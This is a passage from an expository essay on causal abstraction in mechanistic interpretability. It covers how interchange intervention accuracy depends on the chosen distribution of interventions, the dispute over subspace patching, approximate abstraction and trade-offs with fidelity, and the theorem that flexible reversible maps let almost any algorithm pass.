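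Compression alone can't determine the right grain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe explanations as compressions that help people understand, and note that a zip file compresses data without making it easier to understand. They also hold that researchers want to explain how a network generalizes. On that view, the choice of description depends on inputs beyond those already tested.

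### Whether purpose makes proportionality subjective

The main objection to this view is that it makes proportionality no longer a definite standard. If the right grain depends on the audience, two people can disagree about whether an explanation is too detailed without either being wrong. Nobody can calculate the right grain if it depends on a list of virtues with no agreed weights.

Woodward raises a version of this objection in a reply to *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. He accepts that proportionality serves human goals, such as control, but denies that it depends on particular people's interests. A few variables, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about a gas's molecules that affects its other thermodynamic properties. Physics explains why the remaining detail hardly matters, without reference to anyone's preferences. Woodward agrees that people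 often trade proportionality against other goals, but doubts that saying they maximize some utility function "take[s] us very far". Those functions might differ from person to person, and he doubts there is one correct way to make the trade.

Kinney accepts that the right grain is relative. Franklin-Hall had called a criterion independent of human interests a "holy grail" for the philosophy of science, and Kinney replies that it isn't worth looking for. Nature determines which theories are true, but people can state the truth in more or less detail, and what they care about will guide how much detail they choose.

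A more formal reply is to make the purpose an explicit part of the test. A researcher could specify which outputs matter, a loss function $\ell$ that measures how bad each wrong prediction is, and a distribution $D$ of test interventions. The proportional model would then be the coarsest one for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}\big[\ell(\mathrm{Out}(L_i),\ \mathrm{Out}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big] = 0,$$

where $\mathrm{Out}$ selects the outputs that matter. Each choice can change the result. The choice of output did so in the small network that checks whether two inputs are both true. In the insurance example, a loss function that counts only wrong decisions makes the number of cigarettes irrelevant when Smith refuses all smokers. And if $D$ includes arrows, a variable that covers only pairs of shapes no longer passes.

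Once someone has stated these choices, whether a model meets the standard is a question of fact. Even the gas example requires one of these choices, because temperature and pressure are enough only if the effect is another thermodynamic property. Woodward treats a decision-maker with a known loss function as a separate case, where he thinks it is obviously important to take that function into account.

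Purpose can also help choose between variables, which merging values cannot do. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, model an explanation as a message to a listener who must make a decision. Suppose a house burned down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought, and the listener is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. Citing the roof or the drought can be equally informative about what caused the fire, but only citing the roof helps him decide. Similarly, someone who wants to override a language model's comparison of a price with the upper limit needs an algorithm with a variable for that comparison.

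When the speaker doesn't know what the listener is deciding, Harding and colleagues suggest assuming that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome. The speaker should then cite the cause that would make a difference in the most likely range of circumstances. If a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought, changing the roof matters only during droughts, and ending the drought matters only for thatched houses. If droughts are more common than thatched roofs, the speaker should cite the roof. This default purpose doesn't depend on one person's tastes, though the choice of cause still depends on how common each condition is.

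Explicit parameters work best for narrow questions, such as whether to sell a policy or how well a model will do on a fixed set of prompts. They work less well for the open-ended tasks that Geiger, Harding and Icard have in mind, because a researcher can't say which inputs belong to such a task and so can't write down the distribution $D$. Any distribution the researcher chooses will leave out some of the new situations that the explanation is meant to cover.

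## How the choice of interventions decides whether a coarse variable passes

Even when a task has a short, complete list of inputs, researchers must choose how often each one appears in the test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average weighted by those frequencies, so the same coarse variable can be perfectly faithful under one distribution of interventions and unfaithful under another.

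### One mishandled pair

Suppose a network, like the one Geiger, Harding and Icard imagined, solves the hierarchical equality task except that it mishandles one pair. In this example, when the left pair is a triangle followed by a pentagon, the later layers treat the two shapes as equal. The network handles the other eight ordered pairs normally.

To test the two-valued left-pair variable, a researcher copies the left-pair neurons' activity from a source into a base. The base's own left pair doesn't matter, because the swap overwrites it. If the source's left pair is a triangle and a pentagon, the algorithm sets its variable to "different" but the network behaves as if the shapes matched, so the outputs disagree whatever the right pair is. For every other source they agree. If the mishandled pair has probability $p$ among the sources, then

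$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - p.$$

The last column of the table gives the lowest agreement on any intervention that the test allows.

| How the researcher draws sources | $p$ | IIA | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine left pairs equally often | 1/9 | 0.889 | 0 |
| Equal and unequal pairs equally often | 1/12 | 0.917 | 0 |
| The mishandled pair once in 1,000 draws | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Only inputs that the network answers correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 |

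The last row uses a common filter, which discards inputs that the model gets wrong so that its mistakes don't count against the explanation. But this network gives the wrong answer to all nine inputs that contain the mishandled pair on the left, so the filter removes them all and the variable gets a perfect score.

Sander Beckers and colleagues propose using the largest error over all interventions, which Geiger and colleagues contrast with taking an average. On that measure, the variable fails if the mishandled pair is allowed in the test, however rare the pair is. A random sample can easily miss the pair. If it comes up once in 1,000 draws on average, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 draws will never include it.

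A two-valued variable that counted the mishandled pair as "same" would pass under every distribution, although the usual algorithm may still explain more because it allows for misrepresentation. With a different mistake, even the number of values the variable needs can depend on the distribution. Suppose the network always returned True for a triangle and a pentagon on the left. That pair would then act like "same" when the right pair matches and like "different" when it doesn't, so it would need a value of its own. A two-valued variable that counted it as "different" would fail only when the base's right pair matches. Its IIA would be 26/27 with uniform draws and 1 if no base had a matching right pair.

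### States that no input produces

All these tests copy activity from real runs, so in the hand-built equality network they cover only seven of the infinitely many patterns that a researcher could impose on the left-pair neurons.

*Ablation* replaces a component's value with a fixed one, such as zero or an average, to find out what the component contributes. In the hand-built network, setting the four left-pair neurons to zero happens to reproduce the pattern for "same". Setting them to their averages over all nine pairs makes all four active at once. No input can do that, because the neurons in each opposing pair compute opposite differences, so at most one of them is active. The algorithm makes no prediction for this state. If a researcher labels it "different", it becomes another realizer of that value, and the screening-off condition then requires it to have the same effect as the others.

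The type of replacement can also change which parts of a network seem to matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports experiments that added random noise to the inputs of GPT-2 Small. Changing the strength of the noise changed which components the analysis identified as important.

Interchange interventions can also create unnatural states, because they combine activity copied from one run with the remaining activity of another, and there may be no input that produces the combination. This doesn't happen in the equality network, where any left pair can occur with any right pair, but it can happen when a researcher swaps a few directions within a layer.

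### The dispute over subspace patching

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) started a dispute about such swaps. They argued that a swap can change a network's output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) might then find a variable that the swap itself had created.

Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons, which hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first has no influence on it. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could change the output but never varies on real inputs. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

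With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the diagonal between the first two neurons changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third neuron from the source would give the same output, but this swap leaves that neuron unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues reported a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. DAS found a direction in one layer's feedforward block that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average, but swapping the whole block slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output, the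 reduction fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, kept most of its effect after the same correction, flipping 63.1 percent of the answers compared with 74.8 percent before.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that the toy network's third neuron fails the same check, even though both sides agree that it carries the signal. After the correction, a swap from 5 into 1 along that neuron gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the suspect direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers, which they considered a failure to find any structure. In their view, an algorithm with perfect IIA is faithful under the interventions the researchers performed.

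Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the roles of the toy neurons depend on the choice of axes, and they based their argument on real models. The toy network still shows that an unnatural state isn't enough to discredit a swap, because copying only the third neuron also produces a state, (1, 0, 5), that no input produces.

The later paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how far interventions push a network from its natural states and when this matters. In its simple geometric example, the natural states fill a disc. Combining the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point gives a point outside the disc, about 1.41 radii from the center. The paper also reports measurable shifts from the natural states with three common intervention methods,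 including a version of DAS.

Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behavior in ways that the test doesn't detect. A shift that is harmless for a claim about the output can still be pernicious for a claim about the intermediate steps. They also added a training penalty that kept the altered states closer to natural ones. In the experiment on Alpaca, the language model that judged prices, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They describe the penalty as an initial step.

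### Where a variable works and where it fails

A single average also hides which inputs cause the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding them:

1. Keep the inputs that the network answers correctly, and find an alignment for a proposed variable.
2. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs have links.
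4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", and it reached 99.7 percent accuracy. They then deliberately tested a variable that was too coarse, the final answer, at an early location, where its IIA was about 0.78. The method separated inputs where "A and B" is false from inputs where it is true. Swaps mostly worked within each group and failed between groups.

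The location seems to hold only C. When "A and B" is false, C is the final answer, so the coarse variable looks faithful. If "A and B" is true with probability $q$ and C is true half the time, a location that held only C would have an IIA of $1 - q(1 - q)$. In this task $q$ is 1/4, which gives 0.81, close to the measured score. If a researcher tested only inputs for which "A and B" is false, the score would be 1 and would give no reason to split the variable. Li and colleagues did split it, and recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure.

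In their second task, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs had links. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but not for those in the middle. When they selected new inputs by this rule, IIA was 90 percent. Selecting inputs with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98 percent.

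The third task is less convincing. A variable for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities on which the variable scored about 98 percent. Swapping "English" for "English" shouldn't change the answer, so a location with no influence could pass this test. The 2021 study of BERT guarded against this by requiring at least one swap that should change the answer.

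The method therefore helps most when successful swaps within a group change the answer and a researcher can describe the group in advance. The researcher can then state a range for the coarse variable, such as "the first three statements and the last", instead of reporting an average that describes no particular input.

### Guarantees for a stated distribution

Asiaee defines fidelity as an average over two distributions that the researcher must declare, one for inputs and one for interventions. The method calculates a range for the true average, and the guarantee on that range holds even if the researcher checks the result after every test and stops as soon as it looks good. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

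One experiment used a network that recognizes handwritten digits with over 98 percent accuracy. The candidate high-level models were smaller networks that kept some of the 512 units in the original network's second hidden layer. In each test, Asiaee replaced each retained unit's value, with a fixed probability, with its value for another image, then checked whether the original and smaller networks still predicted the same digit. The table gives the results for 256 retained units.

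| How the smaller network was made | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 |

Both columns show the same networks and differ only in the swap probability. At a swap probability of 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify with 95 percent confidence that the best network's fidelity was at least 0.90. A simpler statistical method needed 1,141. At a swap probability of 0.5, none of the smaller networks reached a fidelity of 0.90.

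The method also lets researchers test suspected failures more often and then reweight the results to estimate the original average. This would help them find a rare mishandled pair, but the certificate would still describe only the average. If that pair has probability 0.001, a certificate for a fidelity of at least 0.99 can still be correct even though every swap from that pair fails. Asiaee acknowledges that the guarantee covers only the declared metric and distribution, and recommends reporting results for several distributions.

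Benchmarks make scores comparable by having everyone use the same interventions. Arad and colleagues explain that the *MIB* benchmark assigns a fixed counterfactual input to each original input. The pairs used in the final test determine what the score measures, but the pairing may matter less when researchers are searching for an alignment. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that carefully chosen pairs of base and source inputs added little by themselves during training.

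### Ambiguous interventions

Philosophers of causation have described the same problem in medicine. In Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, hypothetical researchers recommend lowering total cholesterol to prevent heart disease. They don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

In the example, total cholesterol is "medium" if either HDL or LDL is high and the other is low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" therefore has no single effect on heart disease.

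Spirtes and Scheines consider several answers to what the intervention would do. A researcher could report both probabilities, reply "can't tell", or assign a probability to each way of carrying out the instruction. Reporting only one of the two results would be misleading, but a randomized trial could lead a researcher to do so, because its data would not show that the result depended on the drug used to change cholesterol.

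A single interchange intervention avoids this ambiguity because its source supplies one particular realizer, but the ambiguity returns when researchers average over sources. In the cholesterol example, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. Weighting the two kinds of medium cholesterol by how common they are gives an average risk of 0.61, while weighting them equally gives 0.45. Neither average equals the risk for either kind.

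Spirtes and Scheines then change the example so that both kinds of medium cholesterol lead to a heart disease risk of 0.3. The intervention now has a determinate effect on heart disease, whatever the weights are. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* centers its account on this kind of determinacy. But the intervention still has no determinate effect on another disease that depends only on HDL, so a coarse variable can be suitable for one effect and ambiguous for another.

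### Which distribution proportionality requires

For networks also, the weights on the interventions don't matter when IIA is exactly 1, because an average of zeros and ones is 1 only if every intervention with a nonzero probability succeeds. Natural, uniform and worst-case tests over the same finite set of interventions therefore give the same result on whether a variable passes perfectly, though their scores can differ on how serious a failure is.

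Natural input frequencies are useful to someone who wants to know how often an explanation will mislead them in practice. If a triangle and a pentagon almost never appear together, a model that ignores the exception will almost always predict correctly. But these frequencies can change when people use the network for something else. Swaps also have no natural frequencies, because a network in ordinary use never has part of its state replaced from another run, so a researcher has to decide how to pair bases with sources.

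A uniform distribution keeps common cases from outweighing rare ones. It works well for small, artificial tasks, but open-ended tasks have no list of cases to weight equally. The score also depends on what counts as a case. In the mishandled-pair example, weighting the nine pairs equally gives an IIA of 0.889, while weighting "same" and "different" equally gives 0.917.

Judging a coarse variable by its worst case is closest to the screening-off condition, which requires the same effect whichever realizer is present. It also suits safety work, where, as Geiger and colleagues note, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation. But a single exception is enough to reject an otherwise useful variable, and random tests can find a failure but can't prove that none exists. If researchers allowed every state they could impose, dormant directions would probably rule out most coarse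 variables in large networks.

Proportionality, as the two conditions define it, therefore requires success in the worst case, but only over a stated set of realizers. A reasonable set is the states the network reaches on the inputs the explanation is meant to cover. If the explanation is meant to cover the network's mistakes, the set must include states from inputs the network answers incorrectly. The variable "same / different" then fails for the network with the mishandled pair, even if its IIA is 0.999.

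## What approximate abstraction gives up for coarser variables

If a coarse variable has to succeed with every realizer, a single exception rules it out. Approximate abstraction relaxes this requirement, so researchers can accept some wrong predictions in return for a simpler model, much as people use the ideal gas law even though it isn't exactly true of any real gas. To satisfy proportionality this way, they would need a principled method for deciding how many wrong predictions to accept for a given simplification.

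### Average error and worst-case error

The general score of Geiger and colleagues combines a similarity function, a distribution over interventions and a summary statistic. They add a cutoff, $\eta$, and call a high-level model an *η-approximate abstraction* if its score is above $\eta$. (If the similarity function measures distance, the score must be below $\eta$ instead.) Suppose the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the cutoff is 0.9. The two-valued variable for the network with one mishandled pair then scores 0.889 and fails if all nine pairs are equally common, but scores 0.917 and passes if equal and unequal pairs are equally common. The definition includes no guidance on choosing $\eta$.

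Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest error instead of an average:

$$d_\tau(L, H) = \min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i,\,u}\ d\big(\tau(L_i(u)),\ H_{\omega(i)}(\tau_U(u))\big).$$

Here $u$ is a context, a setting of everything outside the model, and $L_i(u)$ is the state the low-level model reaches in that context under intervention $i$. The function $d$ measures the distance between two high-level states. The map $\tau_U$ matches low-level contexts to high-level ones, and the definition uses the most favorable match. $H$ is an approximate abstraction of $L$ if the result is at most some number $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0, the abstraction is exact.

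They also define two milder versions for probabilistic models. One averages the error over contexts but still uses the worst intervention. The other uses the probability that the error is at least some number $\beta$, which suits people who worry about large errors but not small ones.

Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the distance $d$ open, calling the choice "application-dependent". In their example, a model has five variables, including a person's gender and height, and the distance gives each variable a weight. A researcher who isn't interested in gender can give it a weight of zero, so that wrong predictions about gender don't add to the distance. They nevertheless conclude that the framework offers "a principled way to assess the trade-off between abstraction and accuracy". This is true once someone has supplied $d$ and $\alpha$, which the models don't determine.

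One of their results shows why errors at different levels are hard to compare. If a researcher abstracts a model exactly and then approximates the result to within $\alpha$, the total error is at most $\alpha$. If the researcher approximates first and then abstracts, the error can grow by a factor that depends on the alignment, because distances between low-level states may bear little relation to distances between high-level states. For example, 19 and 20 differ by 1, but rounding them down to multiples of ten makes them differ by 10. The same rounding makes 11 and 19 equal, although they differ by 8.

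### The price of rounding

In the rounded-addition example of Geiger and colleagues, we can calculate exactly how much fidelity is lost by using coarser variables. The high-level model rounds each of two numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them, and the test compares the result with the rounded true sum. The same calculation works for multiples of any whole number $g$.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the remainders that rounding discards. If they add up to less than $g$, the two answers match. Otherwise the high-level answer is too low by exactly $g$. When $r_1$ is $k$, exactly $k$ of the $g$ possible values of $r_2$ bring the total to $g$ or more. Of the $g^2$ pairs of remainders, $0 + 1 + \dots + (g-1) = g(g-1)/2$ therefore lead to an error. If all pairs are equally likely,

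$$\text{expected error} = g \cdot \frac{g-1}{2g} = \frac{g-1}{2}, \qquad \text{match rate} = 1 - \frac{g-1}{2g} = \frac{g+1}{2g}.$$

| $g$ | Expected error | Largest error | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 100 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 1,000 | 0.5005 |

Each row of the table removes one more digit from the numbers that the high-level model uses. Removing the first digit adds 4.5 to the expected error, the second adds 45 and the third adds 450. Each increase is ten times the last, so the expected error grows without limit. The same three steps lower the match rate by 45, 4.5 and 0.45 percentage points. Because each drop is a tenth of the last, the match rate never falls below one half.

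The values of $g$ that a cutoff allows therefore depend on the measure used. Requiring an expected error of at most 5 allows any $g$ up to 11, while requiring a largest error of at most 5 allows any $g$ up to 5. Requiring a match rate of at least 0.5 allows every $g$.

Even a change of units can be decisive, since the average error never exceeds one half if researchers express it as a fraction of $g$. Like the match rate, IIA counts a wrong answer the same whether it is off by ten or by a thousand. This doesn't matter when the outputs are True and False, but it may when they are prices.

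### Consistency and lost information

Rounding to larger multiples always makes the fit worse, but some ways of coarsening a model improve the fit. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, imagine a laboratory that wants to simplify a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer. A simpler model that links smoking to a health index has an error of about 0.385, while a model with a single state has an error of 0 because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. A researcher who minimized this error would choose the single-state model, which contains no information. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) had already pointed out this problem and proposed a tentative measure of lost information.

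The error in this example is the *consistency error*. Like the equation for constructive abstraction, it compares two ways of getting a high-level result. One is to intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, and the other is to translate the intervention and run the coarse model. Zennaro and colleagues add a measure of *information loss*, which compares results at the low level. It compares the detailed model's result under an intervention with the result of translating the intervention, running the coarse model, and translating its output back down. Since several detailed results can share one coarse value, the translation back down divides that value's probability equally among them. Two further measures start from a high-level intervention. All four use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

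An abstraction's information loss is always at least as large as its consistency error, but the abstraction with the smallest information loss may not have the smallest consistency error. Zennaro and colleagues show this in a simulation where a program selects a way to simplify a larger model of smoking and health. They use the simplified model to compute a health index and to predict car accidents. The table shows how much the coarse model's probabilities differed from the detailed model's for each of the two settings of smoking.

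| What the program minimized | Gap for the health index | Gap for car accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency error | 0.007 and 0.000 | 0.423 and 0.425 |
| Information loss | 0.085 and 0.118 | 0.252 and 0.086 |

The first abstraction is better for the health index and the second for car accidents. Zennaro and colleagues conclude that users should choose the measure that suits their aim.

A coarse variable can also lose information and still be proportional. In the hand-built equality network, the left pair of shapes produces one of seven activity patterns, and the two-valued variable merges six of them into "different". Suppose a researcher wants to recover the activity pattern as the effect. A triangle followed by a square always produces the same pattern, but going through the coarse model gives "different" and then divides the probability among all six patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1,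 the distance between these results is about 0.81, even though the consistency error is 0 and proportionality requires this merge. If the effect is the network's output, the same merge loses no information. A researcher therefore has to specify what the lost information is about before counting the amount lost against a coarse variable.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A middling score is hard to interpret. If 70 percent of swaps succeed, the algorithm may be mostly right or may be a misleading description of the whole network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) raises this question and suggests that a network may use different algorithms for different inputs.

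Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, variables for partial sums, such as the first number plus the second, had intermediate scores.

The complete sum had a perfect IIA in every layer. But an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final answer reveals nothing about how the network gets there, so Pîslar and colleagues call it the *trivial model*. They measure the *strength* of a hypothesis by the share of inputs that it assigns to any other model. Their method works as follows:

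1. Choose a minimum IIA.
2. For each candidate algorithm, test swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs.
3. Collect inputs for each algorithm, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, for as long as the IIA within the collection stays at or above the minimum.
4. Assign the largest collection to its algorithm, then repeat with the remaining inputs.
5. Assign any inputs that are left over to the trivial model.

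Pîslar and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on 64 logical formulas, such as "not (not X and Y)". With a minimum interchange intervention accuracy of 1, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the formulas. One combination covered 75 percent, using one variable for whether X had a "not" directly in front of it and another for the truth value of X after applying that "not". A different combination covered 88 percent. When they lowered the minimum to 0.8, every algorithm covered all the formulas alone, so combining them no longer helped. The 2021 study of BERT by Geiger and colleagues in effect used the strictest setting, because it looked for sets of examples in which every swap succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, since one failed swap is enough to break up a set.

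In this method, the coarsest model is the most accurate, and adding detail introduces errors. The method shows this trade-off, but strength doesn't measure how detailed an algorithm is. An algorithm with a seven-valued variable would be exactly as strong as one with a two-valued variable if both covered the same inputs. Strength also doesn't account for the added complexity of the combined model, which has more variables and needs a rule for which algorithm applies to which input. For the logical formulas, that rule could be just a list of cases that the search happened to find.

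### Merging values that have different effects

The screening-off condition forbids merging two values with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call their version of it the *abstract invariance condition*. They argue that it often fails when people compress complicated data such as images, and that people can rarely check it because they don't have the true low-level model. Their method allows merges that violate the condition.

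In one example, two insurance companies sell the same three plans. Claims have a 90 percent chance of approval under plans 1 and 3, and a 10 percent chance under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so an analyst merges them into one value, "cheap". The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second company does the reverse.

The instruction "choose a cheap plan" is now ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a random choice between the cheap plans, in the proportions in which each company sells them. The chance of approval is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the first company and 0.26 for the second. More generally, they split a variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a part that it treats as random. They prove that a model built this way agrees with the detailed model on every question that can be expressed in the high-level variables, provided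 that interventions are interpreted this way.

Less obviously, simplifying a variable can require a more complicated model. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan. After the merge, the high-level model needs a direct connection from company to approval, because the company helps predict which cheap plan the customer has. In an experiment with colored images of handwritten digits, Xia and Bareinboim reduced each image to "light" or "dark". A model without the extra connection failed to learn the correct probabilities, while the error of a model with the connection kept falling as the data grew. In a second experiment, an earlier method needed a 16-dimensional representation to generate digits in the right colors and failed with a binary one. The new method succeeded with the binary representation.

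The method would also work for the network that treats a triangle followed by a pentagon as a match. If all six unequal pairs are equally common, the high-level model would predict that "different" acts like "same" one time in six. That frequency is correct, but it doesn't help predict the result of a particular swap.

The proof does not limit how much an analyst may merge. If the analyst merged all three plans, the chance of approval would be 0.82 at the first company and 0.58 at the second. The coarse model would still be consistent, but the plan could no longer explain anything because it would have only one value. The figures also depend on the companies' habits, but a customer who deliberately buys plan 2 has a 10 percent chance of approval at either company.

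### Whether proportionality allows any loss

On Woodward's account, the more proportional of two variables is the one that represents more of the pattern on which the effect depends. This seems to rule out *lossy compression*, which simplifies a description by discarding information that makes a difference. But people often discard such information. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo observe that people say "smoking causes lung cancer" without specifying how many cigarettes, of what kind and over how many years, although including those details would capture more of the dependence. This is especially awkward for Woodward because he treats how people reason about causes as evidence of how they ought to reason.

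Kinney and Lombrozo consider four responses Woodward could give. He could say that people's habits are a poor guide in this case, or that people give up some proportionality for another virtue, such as simplicity. He could also deny that people discard relevant information. Kinney and Lombrozo find that implausible, though they know of no study that has tested it directly. Finally, he could revise proportionality to allow some loss. As models for this revision, they cite methods that use a person's preferences or stipulate an acceptable loss, including the work of Beckers and colleagues.

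Woodward replies that the standard examples involve almost no loss. Citing red is no harder than citing scarlet, so explaining Sophie's pecking requires no trade-off. In the gas example, physics gives "without significant loss" a definite meaning, because large deviations from the predictions of thermodynamics occur only in cases with probability zero.

Kinney and Watson's cigarette brand example is less clear. The chance of dying before 50 was only 0.2 percentage points higher for Marlboro smokers than for smokers of other brands. Suppose half of all people don't smoke, a quarter smoke Marlboros and a quarter smoke other brands. Merging the brands then discards only about 0.15 percent of the variable's information about early death. Most people would call this loss insignificant, but no physical theory specifies how much loss is insignificant here.

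Woodward divides the real trade-offs that people make into two kinds. Some are between proportionality and other aims of causal reasoning, such as generality. For example, "smoking causes lung cancer" applies to more situations than a statement of the exact risk for someone who smokes 20 Marlboros a day for ten years. Others come from limited resources, such as the effort of collecting, remembering or communicating information. Woodward would find it very interesting if most people made these trade-offs in the same way, but he doubts that there is a single correct standard for them and suspects that Kinney and Lombrozo doubt it too.

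This reply helps only some coarse descriptions of neural networks. If a network mishandles a pair that almost never occurs, the two-valued variable resembles temperature and the loss may be negligible, but if the pair makes up a ninth of the inputs, the loss has to be weighed against the benefits of the coarser variable. Physicists have a theory of why exceptions are so rare for gases. Interpretability researchers usually have no such theory for a trained network, so they have to measure how common its exceptions are and decide how many to tolerate.

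### Who sets the exchange rate

In all of these methods, the fidelity given up for coarser variables depends on the user's choices as well as on the network and the high-level model. Depending on the method, the user has to choose a distance and a cutoff, a measure of loss, a minimum IIA, or which values to merge. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) also leaves the choice of distance open. It defines the error of an abstraction as the largest discrepancy over all sets of variables, but allows any distance or divergence between probability distributions.

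Researchers can still compare some models without deciding how much accuracy to give up for a coarser one. If one model is coarser than another and at least as accurate, they can discard the more detailed one. In the equality task, they can therefore choose the two-valued variable over the seven-valued one, since both have an IIA of 1. But the rule doesn't eliminate any models in the rounding example, where every increase in $g$ makes the model both coarser and less accurate. Researchers who prove bounds on a network's accuracy face a similar choice between shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

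A definite purpose can determine how much a detail is worth. In Kinney's insurance example, knowing how much applicants smoke was worth 0.125 per applicant in one case, so the insurer should collect this detail if it costs less than that. But the user also has to choose the right measure of error. Suppose that, in the rounding example, the user would accept an increase of 20 in the expected error for each digit removed. Removing the first digit adds 4.5 to the error and removing the second adds another 45, so the best choice among the powers of ten is $g = 10$. Now suppose the user would instead accept a loss of 20 percentage points in the match rate for each digit removed. Removing one digit lowers the match rate by 45 points and removing two lowers it by 49.5, so neither is worthwhile. But removing three lowers it by only 49.95 points, which is less than the 60 the user would accept, and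 each further digit lowers it very little. The best model is therefore moderately coarse under the first measure but the coarsest available under the second, as long as the numbers have at least three digits to remove.

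## Whether a flexible mapping lets any algorithm pass

An explanation based on causal abstraction consists of a high-level model and an alignment map that connects it to the network. Researchers who weigh coarseness against accuracy usually count detail only in the high-level model. That seems reasonable when the map is simple, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which only rotates a layer's axes before swapping coordinates. But the definition of abstraction also allows maps that bend and stretch the space of network states, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow every reversible map, almost any network that solves a task perfectly can be aligned with any algorithm for that task.

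### The theorem

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. For each possible output, every layer has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
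5. The network solves the task.

If all five hold, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a reversible map under which every interchange intervention succeeds, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is exactly 1.

Sutter and colleagues regard the second and third assumptions as the strongest. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 before training. In small trained networks, they checked 1.28 million random inputs and found no two that produced the same state. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

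The hand-built equality network violates the second assumption, because two triangles and two squares both produce the pattern 0, 0, 0, 0 in the left-pair neurons. Suppose an algorithm stores the first shape and compares it with the second later. If the base's second shape is a triangle, swapping in the first shape from a pair of triangles should have a different effect from swapping it in from a pair of squares. But both pairs produce the same network state, so no map of that layer can give this algorithm a perfect score. The theorem applies only to networks that keep every detail of the input somewhere in each layer, whether or not later layers use it.

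### A map with the answers built in

The equality task shows how the proof works. Suppose a trained network has a different state for each of the 81 inputs, and the algorithm's only intermediate variable is whether the left pair matches.

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 81. Choose a map that turns the state for input 5 into (5, 5), the state for input 12 into (12, 12), and so on. (A real layer has more coordinates, but two are enough here.)
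2. Assign the first coordinate to the variable. This coordinate identifies the whole input, so a table can give the variable's value.
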